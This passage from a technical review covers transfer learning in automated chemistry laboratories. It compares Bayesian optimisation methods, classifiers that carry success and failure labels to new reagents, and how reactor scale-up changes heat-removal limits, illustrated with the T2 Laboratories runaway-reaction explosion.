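A ranking-weighted Gaussian process ensemble fits a separate model to each campaign and combines their predictions. Hickman, Ruža and colleagues, in *Equipping data-driven experiment planning for Self-driving Laboratories with semantic memory*, set out the calculation:

1. Each source model predicts the results of the experiments already completed in the target campaign.
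2. The software counts the pairs of experiments that the model puts in the wrong order.
3. It does the same for the target model, but hides each result in turn so that the model cannot simply reproduce data it has already seen.
4. It repeats the count on many random draws from the models' predictions. A model's weight is the share of draws in which it makes the fewest mistakes, with ties split equally.

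Suppose three conditions gave yields of 20%, 50% and 80% on the target. A source model that predicts 10%, 30% and 40% underestimates the yields but ranks every pair correctly, which is what matters when the aim is to find the best conditions. A model that predicts 70%, 60% and 20% ranks all three pairs incorrectly and receives little weight.

Early in a campaign, however, a useless source can rank the results correctly by luck. A source that orders results at random will rank three of them perfectly one time in six. With ten such sources, the chance that at least one does so is 84% after three results and 8% after five. The protection is therefore weakest at the start, when the source data have the most influence.

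### A source term that fades

Hickman and colleagues' method, SeMOpt, combines two acquisition scores, one from a neural network trained on the source and target campaigns and one from a model of the target campaign alone. The first score has less influence as the target campaign continues.

As a simplified example, suppose the source-based score is 0.9 for condition A and 0.3 for condition B, while the target-only score is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. If the source-based score has a weight of 0.8, the combined scores are 0.76 for A and 0.36 for B, so the laboratory runs A. Once that weight has fallen to 0.2, the combined scores are 0.34 for A and 0.54 for B, so the laboratory runs B.

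Hickman and colleagues compared several methods using measured yields from Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which attach an amine to an aromatic ring. The experiments covered 276 combinations of catalyst, base and additive for each of 15 aryl halides, the molecules that supply the ring. In the search for each halide, the methods with access to source data used the results for the other 14. For five of the halides, the table shows the average number of runs each method needed to find one of the two highest yields.

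| Search | Halide 1 | Halide 5 | Halide 8 | Halide 9 | Halide 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 79.5 | 91.5 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 105.0 |
| Target data only (GPyOpt) | 17.1 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
| Ranking-weighted ensemble | 18.5 | 42.7 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 38.6 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 16.7 | 234.8 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 32.5 |
| Neural network without a fading term | 14.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
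| SeMOpt with the Falcon-GPBO optimiser | 11.0 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

SeMOpt was consistently fast in this form, but the neural network alone did nearly as well and was faster on two of the five halides. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the network's predictions rather than from fading them out. This is unsurprising given how good the source data were, covering 14 similar molecules and including results for bad conditions as well as good ones. A real laboratory's archive would rarely be so complete.

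The ranking-weighted ensemble needed more runs than GPyOpt on every halide, and the difference was clear on halides 5 and 15. Differences between the software packages may explain part of the gap. On five simulated couplings of another kind, the ensemble lost less yield over 20 runs than any search without source data, and a multi-task Gaussian process lost even less. The ensemble's weights are meant to keep poor sources from influencing the search, but these results suggest that the ensemble can still do worse than a search without source data.

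Deep kernel transfer, a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from a neural network trained on the source data, failed most strikingly. On halide 5, it took about 28 runs to find one of the ten highest yields but about 235 to find one of the top two, compared with 92 for random choice. The transferred model presumably ranked the best conditions near the bottom, so the search tried them almost last. A laboratory that stopped after 50 runs would have had a good yield and no sign that it was missing the best conditions.

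### Negative transfer needs a comparison to be visible

Negative transfer has no rigorous definition, according to *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026). In practice, detecting it requires a second search that ignores the source data. Senthil Vel and colleagues warn that it may go unnoticed in real experiments without this second search.

Taylor and colleagues compared each new substrate with the first one, and Faurschou and colleagues compared campaigns on different reactions. In both cases, the later reactions may simply have been easier, which weakens two of the most encouraging laboratory results. Wagner and colleagues did compare searches on the same reaction, and found that the source data helped in one case and hindered the search in others.

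The measured benefit of transfer also depends on when yields are compared. Senthil Vel and colleagues conclude that transfer mainly makes searches faster, since searches without source data often reach similar yields eventually. They describe a system by Kwon and colleagues that combined Bayesian optimisation with a neural network trained on more than a million published reactions. It found high yields sooner than standard Bayesian optimisation, but its lead narrowed as experiments accumulated. A comparison could therefore favour transfer after 10 runs but show no difference after 50.

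Running every campaign twice would use up the experiments that transfer is meant to save. A smaller check would be to let a model without source data choose, say, one run in five. If its choices regularly beat those of the transfer model, the laboratory could stop using the old data. This check would be noisy in a short campaign, and it would miss good conditions that neither model proposed.

### What yields can and cannot tell us about constraints

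In case 2 of the C–H activation work, the model predicted a high yield, but the reaction gave only 14.8%, and the search moved to other conditions. The mistake used one run and about 90 mg of starting material. The algorithm tends to correct such overpredictions because it tests conditions with high predicted yields.

An underestimate lasts longer than an overestimate. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%, and the source data lead the model to predict 30% for a condition that would really give 90%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected improvement is only 0.13 points, but the laboratory will still run the experiment once the alternatives look even less promising. If the model is overconfident and gives a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected improvement is less than a billionth of a point, and in practice the laboratory will never run the experiment, just as if it had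 been prohibited.

A learned constraint, by design, stops the software from running the experiments that could correct it, however high their predicted yield. Other experiments might still shift the constraint's boundary, but only if the model treats them as similar enough to the excluded ones.

Shim and colleagues did something close to this in work that Senthil Vel and colleagues review. A model trained on earlier nickel-catalysed couplings narrowed 29 possible ligands to one, reducing 18,270 candidate conditions to 630. The narrowing was useful, because the searches then found better yields than the earlier experiments. But we cannot tell from those yields whether one of the other 28 ligands would have worked better still.

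The quick recovery in case 2 also does not justify letting a search learn safety limits by trial and error, because a mistake about a safety limit could cause an accident instead of a poor yield.

The success rates in these studies do not apply to constraints either, because yields and limits can depend on different properties. A solvent's boiling point hardly depends on which substrate is dissolved in it at low concentration, so a temperature limit based on boiling could remain valid even when the best conditions for yield change completely. Conversely, a new coupling agent might leave the pattern of yields intact but form a solid that blocks the reactor tubing.

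Methods that work well for yields may also be unsuitable for limits. A ranking-weighted ensemble only has to rank settings correctly, but a safety limit depends on the actual value. In the earlier example of a second engine that runs 10 °C hotter throughout, the first engine's model would rank the temperatures perfectly and still permit settings that overheat the second engine. A source term that fades as runs accumulate is a problem for a different reason, because a pressure limit is as necessary on the hundredth run as on the first.

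Where failure is harmless, a laboratory can test and correct a learned feasibility constraint by occasionally running experiments that the constraint forbids. The best candidates have a high predicted yield and few similar runs in the source data, because a success would be valuable and there is little evidence against it. If several of them work, the constraint is too strict for the new reaction.

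## Carrying success and failure labels to new reagents

Several groups have trained classifiers on success-or-failure labels and applied them to reagents absent from the training data. This is closer to reusing a feasibility constraint than predicting yields is, although the labels come from completed runs, not from vetoes.

### One classifier and ten types of nucleophile

Shim, Kammeraad and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting reaction conditions from limited data through active transfer learning*, used 1,220 palladium-catalysed couplings from earlier screening experiments. In each coupling, an electron-rich partner (the nucleophile) replaces a bromine atom on an electron-poor partner (the electrophile). The data covered ten types of nucleophile and two electrophiles, 3-bromopyridine and 2-bromothiazole, with various catalysts, bases and solvents. A reaction counted as a success if the analysis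 detected any product.

Shim and colleagues described each reaction with 73 computed or measured properties and trained a random forest on one type of nucleophile at a time. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that averages the probabilities its trees predict. Each tree sorts reactions with a few simple tests, such as whether the base binds protons more strongly than some value. They then applied each forest to the other nucleophiles without further training.

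They scored the predictions with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

| Trained on | Applied to | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Benzamide | Phenyl sulfonamide | 0.928 |
| Phenyl sulfonamide | Benzamide | 0.880 |
| Benzamide | Boronate esters | 0.133 |
| Phenyl sulfonamide | Boronate esters | 0.148 |
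| Boronate esters | Benzamide | 0.245 |
| Boronate esters | Phenyl sulfonamide | 0.044 |

Shim and colleagues attribute the pattern to reaction mechanism. Benzamide and the sulfonamide both attach to palladium through nitrogen and presumably react in closely related ways, whereas the boronate esters undergo Suzuki coupling, in which boron passes a carbon group to the palladium. Across all 90 pairs of nucleophile types, scores were mostly above 0.8 when both types belonged to the same reaction class. Diethyl malonate reacts through carbon but by a mechanism similar to that of the nitrogen nucleophiles. It gave intermediate scores, between 0.52 and 0.77 when it was the source and the nitrogen nucleophiles were the targets.

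### Scores below chance

A score of 0.044 means that the classifier ranked the failure above the success in about 96% of pairs. In their supporting information, Shim and colleagues traced this to the electrophiles. With 3-bromopyridine, 39 of 40 boronate reactions had worked, so the boronate models had learned to associate it with success. But all 40 sulfonamide reactions with 3-bromopyridine in the test had failed. The other ten sulfonamide reactions in the test used 2-bromothiazole, and four of them worked.

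Suppose a laboratory turned that lesson into a constraint and allowed only reactions with 3-bromopyridine. It would run 40 experiments that all fail and block all four that work. A constraint that scores far below 0.5 is worse than useless because it steers the laboratory towards the failures, whereas one that scores 0.5 blocks good and bad experiments in equal proportion. Reversing the constraint's predictions would fix it, but the laboratory would need results from the target campaign to know to do that. A few runs can be enough, since three picked at random from the ten blocked reactions would include at least one success 83% of the time.

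High scores need the same scrutiny. On those 50 reactions, a model that preferred 2-bromothiazole would score about 0.93 without using any information about catalysts, bases or solvents. When Shim and colleagues kept only the ten reactions with 2-bromothiazole, the benzamide models averaged 0.55 and the boronate models 0.24. The benzamide models were still significantly better, which supports the mechanistic explanation, but they were barely better than guessing, and ten reactions are too few to conclude much more.

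### A shared mechanism is not enough

In a second test, Shim and colleagues fixed the electrophile as 2-bromothiazole and added combinations of catalyst, base and solvent that were not in the models' training data. They used six types of nucleophile, five of which react through nitrogen. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each pair, with the source campaign on the left.

| Source | Benzamide | Sulfonamide | Alcohols | Aniline | Pyrazole | Alkyl amine |
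|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzamide | – | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Sulfonamide | 0.59 | – | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Alcohols | 0.61 | 0.84 | – | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Aniline | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.79 | – | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Pyrazole | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 | – | 0.94 |
| Alkyl amine | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.62 | – |

The scores depend more on the target than on the source. Every source predicted aniline well, and none predicted benzamide much better than chance. Transfer can also work in one direction only: benzamide data predicted the alkyl amine with a score of 0.93, while alkyl amine data predicted benzamide with a score of 0.56. A single task correlation is the same in both directions, so it would not represent this difference.

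Most sources transferred poorly to pyrazole. It is the only one of these nucleophiles whose reacting atom is part of an aromatic ring, and it is more acidic and less nucleophilic than the others. A chemist who knew only that all five nitrogen compounds undergo the same named reaction would have missed this.

The choice of descriptors also affected transfer. Shim and colleagues compared their physical properties with fingerprints, which list the structural fragments in a molecule, and with plain labels for each compound. Within the source campaign, fingerprints gave the best predictions for four of the six nucleophiles. After transfer, the physical properties were significantly better in 16 of the 30 pairs, fingerprints in 6 and plain labels in 2. A laboratory that chose descriptors by testing only on old data would therefore often pick ones that transfer worse. The model size that did best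 on the source data was not always the best after transfer either. Simpler forests transferred better in 9 pairs, worse in 7 and about equally well in the other 14.

A good ranking also does not make the old labels correct, because the relative risk of different conditions can carry over to a new reagent even when the point at which they start to fail changes. All 18 conditions that the benzamide campaign had tried with 2-bromothiazole gave product with both aniline and pyrazole, including those that had failed with benzamide. A list of forbidden conditions copied from the benzamide campaign would have been wrong about every one of those earlier failures. The benzamide model still scored 0.91 on aniline because it correctly ranked the conditions that did fail, all of which were among the new combinations.

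### Letting new results outvote old ones

Because successes were so common with 2-bromothiazole, Shim and colleagues made their next search harder by looking for reactions that give no product. This experiment is an unusually direct test of learning what to avoid. The target was pyrazole, with 43 possible conditions, of which at most eight failed. In each round, the software picked the three reactions that the model predicted were most likely to fail, looked up the results and updated the model.

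Adding the new results to the old data and retraining did little better than not updating at all. The source campaign had 82 reactions, so even if each of the first three pyrazole results counts five times, they amount to only 15 against 82. The successful method left the old model unchanged and added three small trees each round, trained only on pyrazole data. The old model had five trees, so after two rounds the new trees outnumbered the old ones six to five. By the third round, this method had found more than three of the failing reactions on average, compared with two for a search that had no source data.

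The old trees had to be simple for this to work. Each applied a single test, usually to a property of the catalyst. Deeper trees give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so it takes more new trees to outweigh them. For example, if six new trees each give a failure probability of 0.2 and five old trees each give 0.6, the average is 0.38. If the old trees each give 0.95 instead, the average is 0.54, and the model still predicts failure.

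The method did not always help. For a more complicated amide, starting from benzamide data was slightly worse than starting from nothing. In a transfer between two kinds of boron reagent, the updated model did no better than simpler ways of reusing the source data. Shim and colleagues think this was partly because 39 of the 40 source reactions with one pair of substrates had succeeded, which left almost no failures to learn from.

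In a laboratory follow-up, *Prospective active transfer learning on the formal coupling of amines*, Shim, Tewari and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four difficult substrate pairs in the nickel-catalysed couplings mentioned earlier. Here the label was whether a condition beat the previous best. Yields improved within three rounds for every pair, in one case from 13% to 37%. The source model recommended the same ligand throughout, and they suggest this may be because that ligand appeared in the largest number of successful source reactions. If so, the model may have recommended it because it was common in the data, not because it was better than the other 28. They also report that chemists still have no quantitative way to judge in advance whether source reactions are relevant, so they must rely on intuition.

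### Learning a starting point from other amines

Each of Shim's models started from one earlier nucleophile. A laboratory with many earlier campaigns can also learn how those campaigns tend to differ. Shekar, Nicholas and colleagues did this in *Active meta-learning for predicting and selecting perovskite crystallization experiments* (2022), using 1,870 attempts to grow crystals of lead iodide perovskites. A robot mixed lead iodide, formic acid and an organic amine salt in a solvent, then heated the mixture. An attempt succeeded if it produced a crystal larger than 0.1 mm. Each of the 19 amines counted as a separate campaign, and their success rates ranged from 1% to 62%.

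Suppose that one amine crystallises when the lead concentration is above 1 M and another only above 2 M. A model trained on the pooled data might draw the line at 1.5 M, which is wrong for both. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead looks for a starting model that a few results can quickly move in the right direction. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a neural network and $L_i(\theta)$ its error on amine $i$. One step of training on that amine gives

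$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. MAML chooses the $\theta$ that minimises the total error after this step, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$. What it carries to a new amine is therefore a network that adapts easily, and the boundary itself comes partly from the new amine's own results.

Shekar and colleagues also used an extension called PLATIPUS, which learns a distribution of starting networks. It draws several networks from the distribution, trains each on the new amine's results, and then selects the experiment whose outcome is most uncertain. In the main comparison, every method that used data from the new amine used 20 experiments. PLATIPUS and the other methods that select their own experiments started with 10 random ones and then selected 10 more.

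For most amines, a model that always predicts failure would be right at least 80% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Shekar and colleagues used the balanced classification rate, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identifies correctly. Always predicting failure scores 0.5. They held out each of 16 amines in turn:

| Training data | Best method | Balanced rate |
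|---|---|---|
| Other amines only | Nearest neighbours | 0.64 |
| New amine only, 20 random experiments | Decision tree | 0.57 |
| Both, 20 random experiments | Nearest neighbours | 0.67 |
| Both, 20 random experiments | MAML | 0.74 |
| New amine only, 10 random and 10 chosen | Standard methods | 0.71 |
| Both, 10 random and 10 chosen | PLATIPUS | 0.81 |

Old data alone were thus more useful than 20 random experiments on the new amine. One reason is that a random set of experiments often includes no successes. If one attempt in ten works, all 10 random attempts fail about 35% of the time, and all 20 fail about 12%. With only the 10 random results, PLATIPUS did better than the other methods did after choosing 10 more experiments.

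### Tests on amines the models had not seen

Shekar and colleagues next tried three amines that had not been used to develop the models, and the advantage of PLATIPUS became less clear. Of the methods that combined old data with chosen experiments, all except nearest neighbours did poorly on one of these amines, 4-trifluoromethyl-phenylamine. By a measure of the distance between datasets, this amine was much further from the training amines (174) than the other two were (117 and 121).

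They suggest using such distances to decide which amines suit the method. But the usual form of this measure compares outcomes as well as settings, so a laboratory would need some results on the new amine before calculating the distance. One failure among three amines is also weak evidence for a cut-off.

Nearest neighbours succeeded on the distant amine by accident. The method selected experiments in the order of the list, which was spread evenly over the possible compositions. In the laboratory phase, adjacent entries in the list were similar to each other, and the method learned little from them.

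That phase used four more amines. Each method started with 10 random results, selected 10 more experiments and then predicted which nine were most likely to succeed. Shekar and colleagues ran those nine and repeated the process from a different random start, giving 18 tests per method for each amine. The last column shows the number of successes expected from 18 random experiments.

| Amine | PLATIPUS | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Random |
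|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimethylamine | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4-Chlorophenethylamine | 13 | 3 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 4-Hydroxyphenethylamine | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 4-Chlorophenylamine | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Total of 72 | 41 | 17 | 7 | 19.9 |

PLATIPUS found about twice as many successes as random choice, though it had no advantage on the amine where almost half of all attempts work. The other two methods had the same historical data and the same number of experiments, but did worse than random choice overall. The usefulness of old labels to a laboratory therefore depends heavily on how the model uses them. Adapting took a modest amount of time. Each experiment takes about four hours, so running the 10 requested experiments at two a day takes five days.

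Shekar and colleagues included only amines for which at least one attempt had succeeded, so these results do not cover the mistake of predicting success for an amine that no composition will crystallise. A laboratory moving to an untried amine does not know whether any composition will work, and a model trained only on amines that crystallise has no examples of amines for which every composition fails.

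### Classifiers for unseen reagents in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have more data and separate kinds of novelty more carefully. *Expediting hit-to-lead progression in drug discovery through reaction prediction and multi-dimensional optimization* describes models of the Minisci reaction, which attaches a carbon group from an acid to a nitrogen-containing ring. Of the reactions predicted to succeed, 90.9% worked when the acid and ring were familiar but their combination was new, and 85.4% worked when both were new. The drop is small, but these percentages measure precision, which counts only the reactions that the model allows and so would not fall if the model also blocked many reactions that work.

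*onepot CORE* (2026), which describes a system for making drug-like molecules to order, similarly separates test reactions by whether the model has seen both building blocks, one or neither. Adding the company's own experiments to the training data raised accuracy on amide couplings from 55% to 77% across the combined test set. Guessing would be 50% accurate if successes and failures were equally common, so the model may have been of little use for these reactions without the company's data.

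In the largest of these studies, *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined 11,300 new couplings with published ones, for a total of about 27,500. They counted a yield above 10% as a success and tested a model on groups of reactions unlike those it was trained on. The model's ROC-AUC was above 0.9 for predictions in which it was highly confident. A laboratory could use that confidence to decide which predictions to accept and which to check by experiment.

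Neves and colleagues argue that the diversity of training data matters more than the quantity. Across eight datasets, their diversity score had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on unfamiliar reactions, compared with 0.60 for dataset size. But the score has adjustable weights and includes size as a component. The rank correlation was also slightly higher for size (0.48) than for the diversity score (0.45). The claim is plausible, but eight datasets are too few to settle it.

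Their most useful experiment for anyone inheriting a list of failures involved 11 pairs of molecules that had never coupled successfully. The model ranked 1,092 combinations of catalyst, base and solvent for each pair, and the chemists ran the top four. Of the 44 reactions, 27 succeeded, and 10 of the 11 pairs coupled at least once. The earlier failures were real, but they were due to the conditions rather than the molecules. Three of the pairs had failed under 24 conditions each, after which a chemist might reasonably have given up, while six had failed only once.

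The same caution applies to data collected under a single set of conditions. In *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 970 combinations of substrate and boron reagent with one catalyst, base, solvent and temperature. This is an efficient way to compare reagents, and their classifier did well on held-out reactions, with an F1 score of 0.932 (a measure that combines precision with the share of successes found). But a failure in those data means only that the combination did not work at 80 °C with that catalyst. If a later campaign changes the catalyst, the data don't show which combinations would still fail.

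## Moving to larger reactors and different equipment

A success or failure label also depends on the vessel. A mixture that is harmless in a 0.1 L flask may overheat in a 1,000 L tank, but a model whose only inputs are the reagents, temperature and concentration makes the same prediction for both.

### Why the boundary moves with size

An exothermic reaction produces heat throughout the mixture, but a cooling jacket removes it only through the vessel wall. If every dimension of the vessel doubles, the mixture produces eight times as much heat, but the wall area is only four times as large.

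Take a cylinder as high as it is wide, with diameter $D$, cooled through its side and base. The cooled area is $5\pi D^2/4$ and the volume is $\pi D^3/4$, so the most heat the vessel can lose per unit of volume is

$$\frac{UA\,\Delta T}{V} = \frac{5U\,\Delta T}{D}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. The heat-transfer coefficient $U$ is the heat that crosses each square metre of wall per second per degree of that difference. With $U$ = 300 W/m²K and $\Delta T$ = 20 K, a 0.1 L vessel can lose about 596 W per litre and a 1,000 L vessel about 28 W per litre.

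A reaction releasing 100 W per litre therefore stays under control in the small vessel. In the large one, the 72 W per litre that the wall doesn't remove heats the mixture by about 1 °C per minute, if the mixture stores heat as well as water does. The warmer mixture reacts faster and releases more heat, which leads to a runaway reaction. If the rate doubles with every 10 °C, the mixture will release 200 W per litre once it is 10 °C hotter, while the wall will remove only 42 W per litre.

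The table shows the temperature and concentration limits that follow from the example. The limits apply if the reaction releases 100 W of heat per litre at 60 °C and 1 M, heat release is proportional to concentration, and the coolant is always 20 °C below the mixture.

| Volume | Heat the wall can remove | Highest concentration at 60 °C | Highest temperature at 1 M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 L | 596 W per litre | 6.0 M | 86 °C |
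| 1 L | 277 W per litre | 2.8 M | 75 °C |
| 10 L | 128 W per litre | 1.3 M | 64 °C |
| 100 L | 60 W per litre | 0.60 M | 53 °C |
| 1,000 L | 28 W per litre | 0.28 M | 41 °C |

Each tenfold increase in volume lowers the temperature limit by about 11 °C. Applying the smallest vessel's limit to the largest would permit temperatures more than 40 °C too high, and applying the largest vessel's limit to the smallest would unnecessarily rule out the same range.

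A real laboratory would need to stay well below these limits, because at the limits cooling only just matches the heat release, and a slight rise in temperature increases the heat release more than the cooling. With the coolant at a fixed temperature, the balance in this example is stable only while the mixture is less than 14.4 °C warmer than the coolant.

### Writing the limit as heat release against cooling capacity

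The five temperature limits in the table all express the same condition, which is that the reaction must not release heat faster than the wall removes it. If $q(T,c)$ is the heat release per unit of volume at temperature $T$ and concentration $c$, the condition is

$$R = \frac{q(T,c)}{5U\,\Delta T/D} < 1$$

A classifier given only temperature and concentration must learn a new boundary for each vessel, but one given $R$ can use the same boundary for all of them. The numerator of $R$ depends on the chemistry and doesn't change with vessel size if the mixture is well stirred. The denominator depends on the equipment, and a laboratory can measure it without running the reaction by filling the vessel with warm solvent and timing its cooling. With water and the values above, the temperature difference halves in about a minute and a half in the 0.1 L vessel and in 35 minutes in the 1,000 L one.

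A thermocouple in the small vessel can supply the numerator. At 100 W per litre, the mixture in that vessel settles 3.4 °C above the coolant. To remove the same heat per litre, the large vessel would need a difference of 72 °C, because the required difference increases by the ratio of the two diameters, 21.5.

This kind of rescaling resembles the slope in *ActMOF*, which scales an old model's predictions to fit a new material. That method follows a model by Kennedy and O'Hagan for combining an easily computed approximation with a few results that are harder to obtain. A company with many laboratory runs and few production runs is in a similar situation. For a change of vessel, engineers could calculate the slope in advance from the diameters and heat-transfer coefficients, then use the first cautious production runs to check what the calculation missed.

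None of this works if the record contains only "allowed" or "vetoed", because there is no quantity to rescale. If the reason was overheating, a veto of 1 M at 60 °C makes sense for a 1,000 L tank but is irrelevant to a 0.1 L flask. To reuse the veto, the next team would need to know both the reason and the vessel.

### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes an accident in which laboratory experience did not cover the production reactor. T2, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive called MCMT. In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in the solvent diglyme, releasing hydrogen and heat.

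Between 2000 and 2001, one of the owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. He reported no extreme heating, and the reactor sometimes had to be heated but did not need cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. For vessels of the same shape with the same heat-transfer coefficient, that increase in size reduces cooling per litre by a factor of 21.

The first production batch, in January 2004, released unexpected heat in the first step, and T2 added cooling to that step. Batch 5 had a runaway reaction, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to isolate the problem. At Batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of further chemical or process analysis. On 19 December 2007, Batch 175 burst the reactor and exploded, killing four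 people and injuring 32.

The laboratory record was a poor guide to failures in production. After 110 runs with no failures, the failure rate could be put below 2.7% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2.7%, the chance of three or more failures in ten batches is about 1 in 500, yet T2 had three in its first ten. The calculation is valid only if all batches are alike, and changing the reactor made them different.

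The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause of the explosion, so size alone does not explain it. Because the cooling system had no backup, one faulty valve or blocked pipe could disable it.

The Board also tested the recipe in small sealed cells and observed two reactions. The intended one released heat at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium began to react with the diglyme, heating the mixture at 1,300 °C per minute and bursting the cells. The owner probably did not know about this second reaction. His test batches had never exceeded 193 °C, about 6 °C below where it began, and more batches at the same temperatures would not have revealed it.

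The ratio $R$ would have warned T2 that the first step needed cooling in the large reactor. But it would not have covered the rest of the accident, because it assumes that the cooling works and that $q$ includes every reaction that can occur. A second quantity helps here. The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would heat up if it lost no heat at all:

$$\Delta T_{ad} = \frac{c\,\Delta H}{C}$$

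where $\Delta H$ is the heat released per mole and $C$ is the heat capacity per litre. A 1 M mixture that releases 100 kJ per mole, with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per litre per degree, would heat up by 50 °C. If it starts at 60 °C and the cooling fails, it could reach 110 °C. If a second, violent reaction starts at 100 °C, the recipe is hazardous in a vessel of any size, although a small flask may never show it because it loses heat so quickly.

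This formula contains no vessel dimensions, so a limit based on it should transfer between reactors better than a limit on $R$. The limit still depends on knowing the temperature at which the second reaction starts, and finding that temperature requires a dedicated test. Even many ordinary runs in a well-cooled flask are a poor substitute for that test.

The outcome also depended on the reactor's rupture disk, which bursts to release pressure and which no list of reaction settings would include. The disk on T2's reactor was set at 400 psi. The Board found that a disk set at 75 psi would probably have relieved the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second. The same recipe and cooling failure could therefore have ended in a lost batch instead of an explosion.

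### Which way the error runs between flow and batch

*The impact of continuous flow technology and collaboration between academia and industry* (2026) attributes part of the appeal of flow reactors to their small dimensions, which improve heat transfer and mixing. A tube of diameter $d$ cooled along its length can lose heat at a rate of $4U\Delta T/d$ per unit volume. With the same coefficient and temperature difference as before, a tube 1 mm wide can lose 24,000 W per litre, about 40 times as much as the 0.1 L vessel and nearly 900 times as much as the 1,000 L one.

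A limit that prevents overheating in a batch reactor will usually be too strict for a narrow flow reactor. Applying the batch limit to the flow reactor blocks acceptable experiments, while applying a flow limit to a batch reactor can permit dangerous ones. The second mistake is worse, and it is easy to make when an automated flow system does the exploratory work and someone then repeats the best result in a large stirred tank.

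Temperature limits set by a solvent's boiling point in open flasks are often too strict for pressurised reactors. In the C–H activation campaigns of Taylor and colleagues, the best conditions for the second substrate used acetonitrile at 127 °C and gave an 85% yield. Acetonitrile boils at 82 °C at normal pressure, so it stays liquid at 127 °C only in a pressurised system. A constraint learned from chemists' vetoes on open flasks would have excluded those conditions.

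Conversely, conditions that a batch campaign marked as feasible may fail in flow, because a solid that a stirred flask can tolerate would clog a narrow tube. Slow reactions may also fail in flow, because a batch reactor can run overnight while a flow reactor limits how long the mixture stays inside. A single boundary fitted to all the failures in a batch campaign would therefore be too strict about overheating and too lenient about solids for flow. If the batch team recorded the cause of each failure, the new team could relax the limit on overheating and tighten the limit on solids.

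### Three measurements at industrial scale

Guo, Chai and colleagues (2025), whose work Senthil Vel and colleagues review, applied data from a laboratory flow reactor to an industrial one. The reaction adds methanol to cyanamide in acid to make O-methylisourea. They adjusted the reaction time, the temperature and the amount of sulphuric acid, aiming for high productivity and a low E-factor, the mass of waste per unit mass of product.

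In the laboratory, Guo and colleagues optimised in two rounds with a Gaussian process, first within narrow ranges and then within wider ones. For the move to industrial scale, they replaced the Gaussian process with a neural process, a neural network that summarises the known results and uses the summary to predict results at new settings, with an estimate of uncertainty. A neural process learns patterns from several related tasks, so a few results from a new task can be enough to adapt it. Guo and colleagues made only three new measurements on the industrial reactor.

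The algorithm then favoured conditions that had worked well in the laboratory, and productivity was much higher than before, which the review attributes to the larger reactor. At the same yield and residence time, a flow reactor with ten times the volume makes ten times as much product per hour, regardless of how good the transferred model is. Productivity per litre of reactor would be a fairer measure of the model's contribution.

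All three new measurements also had fairly low yields, so they revealed little about how the industrial reactor behaves under good conditions. Senthil Vel and colleagues note that the search stayed in one part of the available range, which limits what anyone can conclude about the method. The study therefore shows that a laboratory model can guide a search on an industrial reactor after very few measurements, but it does not show whether better conditions existed elsewhere in that range.

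It also does not test a transferred safety limit, because its objectives were productivity and waste. Three well-placed measurements could be enough to check a limit if the physics were already known, as with the slope calculated from vessel diameters. But three low-yield results are a weak check on overheating, because a reaction that converts little material usually releases little heat.

Senthil Vel and colleagues recommend including hardware-related descriptors in the model. For a heat limit, the obvious ones are the wall area per litre, the heat-transfer coefficient and the coolant temperature. For a blockage, the width of the narrowest channel would matter more. These descriptors can help only if the data come from several pieces of equipment. With one laboratory reactor and one industrial reactor, every hardware descriptor changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from the data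 which of them matters. The modeller then has to use knowledge of the physics to choose the descriptors.

### From a robot's vial to a chemist's flask

A change of equipment can alter the outcome even when the amounts stay small. Faurschou, Taaning and Pedersen (2023), in *Substrate specific closed-loop optimization of carbohydrate protective group chemistry using Bayesian optimization*, used a robot to optimise reactions that attach one or two benzoyl groups to a sugar, with 50 mg of sugar in each reaction. They then repeated the best conditions by hand with 250 mg.

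| Product | Reagent | Yield with the robot | Yield by hand, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucoside, one group | Benzoic anhydride | 68% | 47% |
| Glucoside, two groups | Benzoic anhydride | 67% | 64% |
| Mannoside, one group | Benzoyl chloride | 48% | Trace |
| Mannoside, one group | Benzoic anhydride | 48% | 43% |
| Mannoside, two groups | Benzoic anhydride | 95% | 57% |
| Galactoside, two groups | Benzoic anhydride | 89% | 59% |
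| Galactoside, one group | Benzoic anhydride | 44% | 32% |

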